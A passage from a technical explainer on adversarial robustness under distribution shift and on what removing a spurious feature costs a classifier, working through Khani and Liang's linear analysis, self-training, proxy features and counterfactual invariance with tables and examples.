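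The measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the underlying distribution, and that images from different classes may be closer together in a larger sample. Fog, blur or a poor camera could also produce images that fall between the classes. Their proof doesn't show developers how to train the classifier, because it assumes that every possible member of each class is known. The methods they tested performed much better on training images than on test images.

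Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, show how much the distribution matters even when the best possible classifier makes no errors. Suppose an input consists of d numbers, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and an adversary can change each number by up to ε. In one problem, the correct answer depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2. An adversary succeeds only if that number is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε. In another problem, the correct answer depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds d/2. There the robust error is at least

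1 − 1/(4dε²).

For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the robust error is about 6% in the first problem and at least 92% in the second, where the true value is close to 100%. In the second problem, the sum has a standard deviation of 16, and an adversary who moves every number in the same direction can shift it by about 96, or six standard deviations. Almost no input has a sum farther than that from the middle, so the adversary can flip nearly every answer. A classifier with no errors on unperturbed inputs can therefore be fairly robust or almost completely fragile, depending on how the correct answer is spread over the input.

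Ding and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real images. They trained a network to be provably robust on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel. With every pixel rounded to black or white, at most 3.00% of the test images were misclassified or open to attack. With the original grey tones, the same method could only guarantee a limit of 37.70%. People read both versions equally well. A plausible reason for the difference in guarantees is that a change of 0.3 can move a grey pixel past the midpoint but not a pure black or white one.

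The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues pushed the colour values towards 0 and 1, trained a new network on the altered images, and attacked it. Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.4% on strongly altered ones. With ordinary training, accuracy on images that had not been attacked fell only from 95.0% to 92.9%. Changing the brightness also altered the results.

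A robust classifier can be easier to train on a dataset that is harder to classify. On pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy, and training against perturbations gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, accuracy from ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

Distance between classes only partly explains why models become more robust on some datasets than on others. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of a blurred version. Robustness was still 98.6% on the black-and-white version, compared with 91.3% on the blurred one. They found no single property of the data that predicts how robust a model can become.

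### The same model on new data

Ding and colleagues trained a new model for each version of the data, so their results concern how much robustness is achievable. Someone who deploys a model needs to know what happens when the model stays the same and the data change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 706 models trained to resist perturbations. The models were attacked on the original test images and on images from 23 dataset shifts, which included images from other sources and effects such as fog, blur and noise.

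The robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 fell from 70.7% on the original test set to an average of 44.4% under the shifts. Its accuracy on images without an attack also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%, which explains only part of the loss. The model's correct answers also became less likely to withstand the attack. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, about 76% withstood it on the original data and about 58% under the shifts.

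Losses varied widely between shifts. CIFAR-10 models lost 18 percentage points on average, but 30 in fog and 38 on a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of the same classes. Under random noise, the average loss was 9 points, but one model lost 46.

Li and colleagues also found that, under many of the shifts, robust accuracy on the original data linearly predicted robust accuracy on the new data. A developer can therefore use the original test to choose between models, but would overestimate how robust the chosen model is in use. Some models don't fit this linear relationship, such as the one that failed under noise. It ranked 22nd on the original data and 57th once Li and colleagues included the shifts and unfamiliar attacks.

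A small drop in performance alone doesn't make a model a good choice. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for systems that predict the movements of road users, compares each model with a simple baseline on the same data and with a counterpart trained without the shift. Both comparisons are needed because a model that performs poorly to begin with may lose little. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 model lost 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. The top model lost 26 points but still finished 19 points ahead.

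Recent tests on driving scenes show that even the kind of failure can change with the data. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests how models that locate objects in images respond to adversarial patches, patterns placed in a scene to mislead a model. The researchers developed the patches on other data, then tried them on images from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The attacks' success rate rose in some cases and fell in others, so the new data weren't consistently harder for the models.

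On the original data, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B mostly failed by not reporting the object, which happened in 56.7% of cases. On the Waymo images this rate dropped to 4.6%, but the overall failure rate fell much less. Most of the remaining failures were wrong locations or wrong objects. The paper describes these as more dangerous, because the rest of the system can't detect them the way it can detect a missing answer. A developer who relied on the original test might have added a check for missing objects, which would have caught few of the failures on the Waymo images.

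These studies attacked the models rather than certifying them. Li and colleagues mention that in 2022 Sun and colleagues examined certified models under image corruptions for a few methods. Existing certificates stay valid under any shift in the data, but certified accuracy has to be measured again.

### Stating the result

A claim of robustness to perturbation has to name ε, the type of change, the attack or certificate, and the test distribution. For the top model in OODRobustBench, the claim would read: "On the CIFAR-10 test set, the model classified 70.7% of images correctly under the MM5 attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range." A second sentence would give the 44.4% figure for shifted data and list the shifts. Readers need these details to judge whether the figures apply to their case, and "The model is 71% robust" omits them.

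The value of ε can be interpreted only if its scale is known. For example, ε = 8/255 on colour values from 0 to 1 is the same limit as ε = 8 on values from 0 to 255.

The type of change determines which threats the figure covers. A text certificate might guarantee that one or two character edits leave the prediction unchanged. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" takes seven edits, so the certificate would not cover that swap, which a core model ignores by construction. A developer also cannot assume that training against small changes removes a model's reliance on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that such training can increase or reduce that reliance.

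For an attack, the report should give the name and settings, because a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. For a certificate, it should give the method, the probability of a false certificate and any time limit. In both cases, it should state whether the percentage covers all test inputs or only those the model classified correctly before perturbation.

A description of the test distribution needs the number of inputs, their source and how they were processed, as well as the name of the dataset. The number matters because a result of 76 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Source and processing matter because a change in brightness was enough to alter the results of Ding and colleagues. If an operator later installs a different camera or changes the image processing, someone has to measure robust accuracy again, even though the model hasn't changed.

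## Predicting what removal will cost

A core model that ignores s can be less accurate than the full model, and the proof of its stability doesn't show how much less. Khani and Liang distinguish three causes of the loss. The core features may be too noisy or incomplete to determine the answer. Removing s may also damage core features. Or the training data may lack some kinds of input, in which case removing s changes the predictions for those inputs, making them better or worse. Earlier research had identified the first two causes, and Khani and Liang added the third.

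### Noisy or incomplete core features

If z does not fully determine y, s can supply information that z lacks. This is why the core model lost 15 points in the earlier example, where z matched y only 80% of the time. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves for linear regression that such a loss remains even with unlimited training data.

Suppose a model predicts students' knowledge from a test score, which equals their knowledge plus random noise with variance 1. In one group, knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. In another group, half as large, the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. The best linear prediction from the score x alone is

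(8/11)x + 6/11.

The slope is below 1 because some of the variation in scores is noise, so the formula pulls every score towards the overall mean of 2. If the model also uses group membership, it can pull each score towards that group's own mean. The best formulas are 0.4x + 0.6 for the first group and 0.4x + 2.4 for the second, and the average squared error falls from 0.73 to 0.40. But two students with the same score now get predictions 1.8 apart if they belong to different groups. Removing group membership closes that gap and brings the error back up to 0.73. A more accurate test would make this increase in error smaller, but giving the same test to more students would not.

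In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available feature with models that used only causal features, meaning those known to influence the outcome. They tested 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In all 16, the models with every feature did at least as well, within the margin of error, both on data from the training domain and on data from a new domain, such as a different population. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

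But Nastl and Hardt removed far more than one known spurious feature. They kept 4 of 25 features for predicting diabetes, and 5 of 7,491 for predicting the length of a stay in intensive care. Their results are a reason not to drop everything that isn't clearly a cause, but they don't show how much dropping a single feature would hurt performance. In one exception, models predicting whether students would answer a question correctly did better in new domains without the feature for the skill being tested, although that skill clearly affects the answer.

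Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the general pattern to hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of these confounders changes between domains, a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still help prediction by carrying information about them. In slides for a talk on this work, *When Shifts Happen*, they report that a model built from decision trees was 69.9% accurate in new domains with causal features only and 77.0% with all features. But a simple neural network did slightly better with a broad selection of possibly causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

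The drop in accuracy on familiar data can also be a poor guide to the change in accuracy on other data. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes text classifiers trained on examples in which noise replaced the words that people had not marked as reasons for the label. In one comparison, accuracy fell by about 10% on familiar data but rose by 1.5% on data from another source. In a second comparison, it fell on both.

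### Damage to the core features

The Stanford AI Lab post describes a model that identifies sports from photographs. Trying to remove information about the athlete's gender also blots out the weights and the bar, the best evidence that the sport is weightlifting. Deleting a separate column from a table, or masking one word, is much less likely to remove other useful information.

Some loss is unavoidable if the predictions must carry no information about s. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group. A classifier whose predictions are independent of the group must predict "yes" for the same share p of each. It is wrong for at least |0.8 − p| of the first group and |p − 0.2| of the second. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30%, however good the data. Khani and Liang credit the general result to a 2019 paper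 by Zhao and Gordon.

This limit does not apply to a core model, because the only requirement is that it not use s as an input. If z determines y, the core model can be correct every time while predicting "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

### Gaps in the training data

Khani and Liang then rule out both noise and damage. In their linear model, d core features determine the answer and the spurious feature exactly:

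y = θ*·z and s = β*·z.

The vectors θ* and β* hold the true weights, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Since s is a function of z, it adds no information, and deleting it leaves z intact, so it might seem that removal could only help.

There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds this solution in linear regression if all weights start at zero.

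Some combinations of features never vary in the training data. Let Π be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector in the directions the training inputs cover, and let Q = I − Π keep the rest, the unseen directions. The core model's weights are Πθ*, which are correct in every seen direction and zero in every unseen one.

The full model also has a weight w for s, and it minimises

‖θ‖² + w²

among all weights that fit the training data. For any given w, the smallest θ that fits is Πθ* − wΠβ*. Substituting this into the sum and setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

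w = (θ*·Πβ*) / (1 + β*·Πβ*).

The weight on s is therefore large when θ* and β* agree in the seen directions. The full model uses s because s lets it fit the same data with smaller weights overall.

Because s = β*·z, we can rewrite the full model as weights on z alone and compare it with the core model and the truth:

Core model: Πθ*

Full model: Πθ* + wQβ*

Truth: Πθ* + Qθ*

The core model, the full model and the true parameters all agree in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, the core model's parameters are zero and the full model's are a multiple of β*. Removing the feature hurts accuracy if that multiple is closer to the true parameters than zero is.

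### An example with three features

Khani and Liang illustrate this with θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, −2]. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], for which y = 2 and s = 1.

The core model's weights are [2, 0, 0]. For the full model, the formula gives w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1, with weights [1, 0, 0] on z. Its squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for the core model. Replacing s with β*·z turns the full model into [2, 2, −2], which has the right weight for the second feature but the wrong sign for the third.

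| Test input z | Correct answer | Core model's prediction | Full model's prediction | Core model's squared error | Full model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 0] | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 16 |
| [0, 1, 1] | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Let Σ₂₂ and Σ₃₃ be the average squares of the second and third features in the test data, and Σ₂₃ the average of their product. The core model's error is 4(Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ + Σ₃₃) and the full model's is 16Σ₃₃. Removing s therefore reduces the error exactly when

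Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃.

Removal hurts on data where the second feature varies a lot and helps where the third does. Khani and Liang's text and the Stanford AI Lab post both mistakenly state the reverse, but this result follows from the weights they give.

### The general condition

Proposition 1 in Khani and Liang's paper extends this comparison to any number of features. For a test input z, let r_y = θ*·Qz be the part of the answer that the core model misses, and let r_s = β*·Qz be the part of s that comes from unseen directions. The core model's error is E[r_y²], and the full model's is E[(r_y − w r_s)²]. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

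w²E[r_s²] − 2wE[r_y r_s].

The full model has the lower error exactly when this is negative, which requires two things:

- w has the same sign as E[r_y r_s];
- |w| < 2|E[r_y r_s]| / E[r_s²].

In the paper's matrix notation, E[r_y r_s] is β*·QΣQθ* and E[r_s²] is β*·QΣQβ*, where Σ holds the average products of the core features in the test data.

The ratio E[r_y r_s] / E[r_s²] is the best weight on s for the unseen part of the test data. Removing s increases the error if the trained weight w is closer to this best weight than zero is. The full model therefore has lower error if the relationship between s and y in the training data roughly continues beyond the training data.

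The condition involves Σ, so changing the test data can change which of the two models has the lower error, even if θ*, β* and the training data stay the same. How much removing the feature increases error therefore depends on the test distribution, although the stability that removal provides does not.

### Separate features and balanced data

Khani and Liang's Corollary 1 shows that removal isn't guaranteed to be safe even if the features that determine s have nothing to do with the answer. With at least four core features, few enough training examples, and any θ* and β* that aren't multiples of each other, they can construct a training set and two test sets such that removal hurts on one test set and helps on the other.

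An example with three features shows how removing s can help on one input and hurt on another. Let the correct answer y equal the first feature, let s equal the second, and let the third affect neither. The only training example is [1, 1, 1], where y and s are both 1. The core model gives each feature a weight of 1/3, while the full model gives each feature 1/4 and s another 1/4. The correct answer is 0 for both [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. On [0, 1, 0], the core model predicts 1/3 and the full model 1/2, so removal helps. On [0, 0, 1], the core model predicts 1/3 and the full model 1/4, so removal hurts. The full model does better there because it puts some of the weight on s, which leaves less on the irrelevant third feature.

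Khani and Liang find a special case in which removal never increases the error. Their Corollary 3 requires separate features and test data in which all core features are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that Σ is the identity matrix. Then E[r_y r_s] equals β*·Qθ*. Since β*·θ* is zero, this is −β*·Πθ*, which has the opposite sign to w. Few real datasets meet that condition. If β* is instead a multiple of θ*, then s is a rescaled copy of the answer, and removing it never reduces the error.

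Balancing the data doesn't determine whether removal will help or hurt, either. A dataset is balanced when s and y are independent, for example because each identity term appears equally often in toxic and harmless comments. Corollary 2 shows that for almost any list of values for s and y, balanced or not, removal can help or hurt with exactly those values in both training and testing.

In Khani and Liang's example, θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training inputs are [1, 0, 0, 0], with answer 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with answer 0. The spurious feature is 1 for both, so it carries no information about the answer, but the full model still gives it a weight of 1/3.

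For the test inputs [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1], the answers y are again 1 and 0, and s is again 1 for both. The core model predicts 0 twice, for an average squared error of 0.50. The full model predicts −1/3 twice, for an error of 0.94. The test inputs [0, 0, 1, −2] and [0, 1, 0, 0] have the same values of s and y, so any table of how often s and y occur together would be the same for both pairs. But on this second pair the full model's error is 0.22, while the core model's is still 0.50.

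### Robust error always favours the core model here

The comparison is simpler if an adversary can change s, because the core model's robust error is then never higher than the full model's in this linear setting (Khani and Liang, Proposition 2). The proposition assumes that the length of z is at most some number γ and that the adversary can choose any s′ between −γ‖β*‖ and γ‖β*‖, the range that s could take.

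The proof needs only one choice of s′. The full model predicts (Πθ* − wΠβ*)·z + ws′. If the adversary sets s′ to β*·Πz, the terms with w cancel and the prediction becomes Πθ*·z, which is the core model's prediction. This value of s′ is always within the permitted range, so on every input the full model's worst-case error is at least as large as the core model's. The two robust errors are equal when w is 0, because the models are then identical.

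In the three-feature example, the full model has no error on [0, 1, 0], where s is 2. Setting s′ to 0 makes it predict 0, as the core model does, with a squared error of 4. With γ = 1, the adversary can also choose s′ = −3, which makes the prediction −3 and the squared error 25.

The inequality holds for every distribution of such inputs, but it is a result about minimum-norm linear regression. For other kinds of model, it has to be checked by experiment.

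### Experiments on faces, digits and comments

Khani and Liang tested whether the same effects appear in classifiers that don't meet the theory's assumptions. In each experiment they used few labelled examples, repeated the training 50 times and averaged the results.

The lipstick experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The researchers trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photographs and tested it on 10,000. The full model received the photograph and an extra number stating whether the person wore earrings. The core model didn't receive that number, although any earrings were still visible in the photograph. Among people with earrings, almost five times as many wore lipstick as didn't.

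| Group | Share of people | Full model's accuracy | Core model's accuracy | Full model's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |

The overall loss of one point combines large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy rose by 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell by 11 points for people with both. The full model's robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy in the two groups that break the pattern, because the earrings number already moves the prediction toward the wrong answer there and an adversary gains nothing by changing it.

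We can also use these figures to predict accuracy in a different population. If the four groups were equally common and accuracy within each stayed the same, the full model would be right 73.3% of the time and the core model 77.6%. Removing the feature would then raise accuracy by four points instead of lowering it by one.

Average accuracy can also conflict with robustness when developers keep s. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) analyse models trained with extra weight on under-represented examples. They find a trade-off between average accuracy and worst-case robustness to distribution shift, and this trade-off depends on the size of the weights.

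Khani and Liang's second dataset, Double-MNIST, tests the case of separate features. Each input is two handwritten digits side by side. The task is to name the left one, and the spurious feature is the label of the right one, which matches the left 90% of the time. Removing that label lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, even though the right-hand image does not affect what the left-hand digit is. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% where the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% where they differed. The full model's robust accuracy was only 47.3%.

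With more training examples, the gap between the two models shrank. The theory predicts this, because more examples leave fewer unseen directions in which the models can differ.

To classify toxic comments, Khani and Liang used a logistic regression on word frequencies, with 17 identity terms and 500 labelled examples. Removing the terms lowered overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. It also reduced the largest difference in accuracy between any two terms, from 20.5 points to 1.8 on harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 on toxic ones.

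The change was largest for the word "gay". Accuracy on harmless comments containing it rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40, changes that could not be predicted from the average loss of 1.1 points. A site that adopted the core model would flag fewer harmless comments by or about gay people but would miss much more of the abuse aimed at them.

Some of that loss comes from labels that depend on the identity term, not from gaps in the training data. Khani and Liang found comments that are toxic about some groups but not about others, and biased labels such as "toxic" for "username is gay". A model without the identity term can't reproduce either kind of label. When the label is biased, the core model's answer is better than the label, so the measured loss is not a real loss.

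### Regularisation, scale and slow learning

Khani and Liang's theory covers models with more features than examples. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show that a model can also rely on s when data is plentiful, if its training penalises large weights. They measure this reliance by combining the spurious feature from one example with the core features from another, such as a boat's background with a truck, and calculating how strongly the model's output varies with the first example's answer.

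Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, the model's reliance on s is zero on average. It rises as the penalty λ increases from zero, then falls once λ is so large that all the weights are tiny. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the λ with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A developer who tunes λ for accuracy on familiar data will therefore get a model that uses s. Reliance also tends to grow when s is strongly correlated with the core features, or when it varies mainly in a few simple ways, as a plain blue background does.

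The result extends to very wide networks in which only the last layer is trained. Such a network behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty even if the developer sets λ to zero.

These theorems compare different penalties, not full and core models, so they don't predict how removal changes accuracy. Removing a feature can even reduce error on the training distribution. For example, let y = z, let z and s both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let λ be 0.1. With unlimited data, the full model gives z a weight of 0.81 and s a weight of 0.14, and its average squared error is 0.014. The core model gives z a weight of 0.91, and its error is 0.008. The full model has the higher error because spreading the weight over two correlated inputs reduces the penalty but makes the predictions less accurate.

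The effect of removing s also depends on its scale. In the three-feature example, multiplying s by 10 before training raises its effective weight from 1 to 1.98, and dividing it by 10 lowers the weight to 0.02. The information in s is the same, but a larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution uses it more. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, Khani and Liang tuned a multiplier for the earrings number in the CelebA experiment. A different multiplier could have changed how much removal reduced accuracy.

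*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear classifiers trained on a neural network's internal representations. The usual training methods favour directions in which the data vary a lot. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction. In a simulation, the researchers made the spurious feature five times as large as the core feature and had it match the answer in 90% of examples. Their formula for whitened data with many noise features gives the core feature a weight of 0.97 and the spurious feature a scale-adjusted weight of 0.02. The classifier still receives s, so whitening doesn't provide the guarantee that removal does. But if whitening greatly reduces a full model's reliance on s without hurting its accuracy, the scale of s probably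 explained much of that reliance.

Without whitening, the classifier in this simulation uses s for most examples and irrelevant noise to fit the exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) builds its proof around a classifier of this kind, which gives the core feature no weight. Such a classifier can label every training example correctly and still fail on new exceptions.

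In some cases the spurious feature s prevents a network from learning the core features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained to tell whether two binary inputs differ. A third input, the spurious feature, nearly always matches the answer. Neither of the first two inputs is informative alone, so the rule is harder to learn than the spurious feature, and the network learns the spurious feature first. It then gets most examples right by a wide margin, so further training does little to teach it the rule.

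LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, when exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the pattern and 0% on the exceptions. This takes about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the spurious feature. Removing the spurious feature s should then barely reduce average accuracy and should fix the errors on the exceptions. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but retains the spurious feature.

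### Estimating the cost for a particular system

Proposition 1 can't replace a test, because it requires the true weights in the directions without labelled data. Unlabelled inputs show how s depends on z and which inputs are common in use, but not the correct answers.

However, developers only need to label the inputs on which the full and core models give different answers, since removal doesn't change accuracy on the rest. If the models disagree on 6% of a large unlabelled sample from the intended use, removal can't raise or lower accuracy in that use by more than about six points. Labelling the inputs in that 6% shows how often each model is right on them. Developers should train both models on the same data, and train each several times, since random starting weights alone can easily change accuracy by a point.

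The results should be broken down by s and y, as in the CelebA table, and weighted by how common each group will be in use. The average alone would not have shown the 40-point loss on toxic comments containing "gay".

Repeating the comparison with different amounts of training data helps find the cause of a loss. If the gap shrinks as the data grow, the Stanford AI Lab post recommends collecting more diverse examples. Khani and Liang also recover much of the loss on CelebA with robust self-training, which uses the full model's predictions on unlabelled data to train a model without s. If the gap levels off above zero, more examples of the same kind won't close it. The core features then need to be measured better, for example with sharper images, unless the removal step is destroying them.

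## Checking whether the feature returns by another route

A model produced by robust self-training passes every swap test because it doesn't take s as an input. But it learns to imitate the full model, so it can make the same mistakes.

### Learning from the full model's labels

Khani and Liang adapted the method from research on input perturbation. Developers first train the full model on the labelled examples. They use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples for which s is known, and then train a model without s on both sets. This last step minimises

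Σ loss(M(zᵢ, 0), yᵢ) + η Σ loss(M(zᵤ, 0), F(zᵤ, sᵤ)) + λC(M),

where F is the full model, the second sum runs over the unlabelled examples, and η sets how much the full model's labels count. M never receives s, but the labels in the second sum depend on s. M can therefore reproduce them only by using something in z that varies with s.

In the linear setting of the previous section, z determines s exactly, so M can reproduce the labels perfectly. Proposition 4 in Khani and Liang's paper gives the resulting weights, provided there are more independent unlabelled examples than features:

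Πθ* + wQβ*.

These are the weights we got earlier by substituting β*·z for s in the full model.

In the three-feature example, the full model has weights [1, 0, 0] on z and a weight of 1 on s. Suppose the unlabelled inputs have z values [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Their values of s are 1, 2 and −2, and the full model labels them 2, 2 and −2. The only linear model on z that fits these labels has weights [2, 2, −2] and no weight on s.

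At z = [0, 0, 1], the full model and the self-trained model both predict −2, although the correct answer is 2. Changing s from −2 to 0 while keeping z fixed moves the full model's prediction to 0 but leaves the self-trained model's at −2. All three statements about removal hold for the self-trained model, but its squared error on this input is still 16, compared with 4 for the core model.

The two models agree only on data points where s = β*·z. Khani and Liang state that the models agree on any data point, but their proof substitutes β*·z for s, and the models can't agree everywhere because only one of them uses s.

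The Stanford AI Lab post presents self-training as a way to keep the full model's assumptions about unseen directions without relying on the spurious feature. Keeping those assumptions helps only where they are right, as they are at [0, 1, 0].

Removing s therefore protects against changes to s alone, but not against changes that also affect features from which a model can infer s. In the CelebA experiment, a swap test changes only the number that records earrings. Actually taking off the earrings would also change the photograph, and a model that never receives the number may still respond to the change in the photograph.

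The experiments agree only partly with Proposition 4, which implies that the self-trained model should match the full model in every group.

| Test data | Full model | Core model | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| CelebA, lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Double-MNIST, all pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
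| Double-MNIST, digits match | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Double-MNIST, digits differ | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

On CelebA, the self-trained model's accuracy within the groups stayed close to the core model's. The gap between the best and worst groups was 62 points for the full model and about 27 for the self-trained one. This is better than the theory predicts, and Khani and Liang don't explain it.

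On Double-MNIST, the full model's behaviour largely came back. Where the digits differ, accuracy fell about 70% of the way from the core model's level to the full model's. This probably differs from the earrings result because a small network can read the right-hand digit from its image much more easily than it can find earrings in a photograph.

Robust accuracy does not show that the feature has returned. On Double-MNIST, the self-trained model has 92.7% robust accuracy, compared with 47.3% for the full model. But on examples where the digits differ, it is only 3 points more accurate than the full model.

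Language models can also pick up a trait from another model's output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became obsessed with cats too. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur with other methods. Still, developers who train on another model's output can't rule out an inherited trait by searching the data for explicit mentions of it.

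### Stand-in features and unawareness

The removed feature can also return when all the labels are correct. In the worked example from the section on proofs, z matches y 80% of the time and s matches y 95% of the time. Suppose another input, t, equals s 90% of the time and has no other connection to y or z. Then t matches y 86% of the time. If developers delete s and keep t, the best model predicts from t and ignores z.

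| Measurement | Full model | s removed, t kept | s and t removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training data | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| Predictions that change when s is swapped | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy where t equals s | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy where t differs from s | 95% | 5% | 80% |
| Accuracy if s matches y only 10% of the time | 10% | 18% | 80% |

The model that keeps t passes the swap test perfectly. But when s stops matching y, t stops too, and accuracy falls to 18%. This doesn't contradict statement (3), which guarantees a constant error only if the remaining inputs keep the same joint distribution with y. Because t follows s, a change in how s relates to y breaks that condition.

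Fairness researchers call removing a protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". The long-standing objection to it is that other features can stand in for the removed one. For example, a lender may delete race from its loan applications but keep the postcode, which carries much of the same information in a segregated city. The lender can still prove that changing the entry for race never changes a decision, but this doesn't establish that applicants of different races with the same finances get the same decisions, which is usually what people want to know.

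Deleting every stand-in is rarely practical, because many useful inputs carry some information about s. For example, income may differ between racial groups and also affect whether someone can repay a loan. Whether the lender should keep such an input depends on why it differs between groups, which the lender can't determine from the inputs alone.

### A stricter requirement

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* proposes a requirement that covers some of these indirect routes. Let x(s) be the whole input as it would have been if the spurious feature had had the value s, with everything that doesn't depend on s left unchanged. A model M is counterfactually invariant if

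M(x(s)) = M(x(s′)) for all s and s′,

except on inputs that occur with probability zero. When s changes, everything that s influences changes with it, whereas a swap test changes only the entry for s. In fairness research the same requirement is known as counterfactual fairness.

To apply the definition, we need to know what s causes. Khani and Liang assume that z determines s. A different s would then leave z unchanged, so the self-trained model [2, 2, −2] is counterfactually invariant. But if s causes the second feature, a different s would have changed that feature and therefore the prediction, so the model is not invariant. The core model, [2, 0, 0], is invariant in both cases. We can't tell from the data which case applies, because s = β*·z in both.

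Requiring counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. Suppose a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful, and the model must be invariant to the review's sentiment s. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Length then depends on sentiment, so the model can't use it, even though length affects the votes and would help predict them on any website.

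Nobody can observe how the same customer would have written the same review in a different mood, so developers can't test the definition directly. They can test for statistical patterns that it implies, and these depend on how the data arose:

- If the answer influences the input, as when a critic's star rating shapes the text of the review, predictions must be independent of s among examples with the same correct answer. Fairness researchers call this equalized odds.
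- If the input influences the answer, and s and y are linked only by a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of s overall, which is known as demographic parity.
- If the input influences the answer, and the link between s and y comes only from how people selected the examples, equalized odds applies again, provided that the parts of the input that s influences add nothing to the prediction of y once s and the rest of the input are known.

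The choice between the two patterns matters because they usually conflict. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of another, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

The researchers tested this on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried a spurious signal, and penalised the model during training for violating one of the two patterns. With the penalty that suited the data, swapping the signal changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the other penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. In another experiment, on unaltered reviews, the unsuitable penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

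If the causal assumptions are right, a model that violates the pattern isn't counterfactually invariant. But a model can satisfy the pattern without being invariant, as Teuber and Beckert's program with equal approval rates did.

Under conditions similar to those above, the requirement also gives a guarantee about new data. Among counterfactually invariant models, the one with the lowest error on the training distribution also has the lowest error on every distribution with the same causal structure and the same share of each answer. This guarantee covers a specified family of distributions, so it is broader than a test result but narrower than the guarantee that swapping s changes nothing.

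### When there are several spurious features

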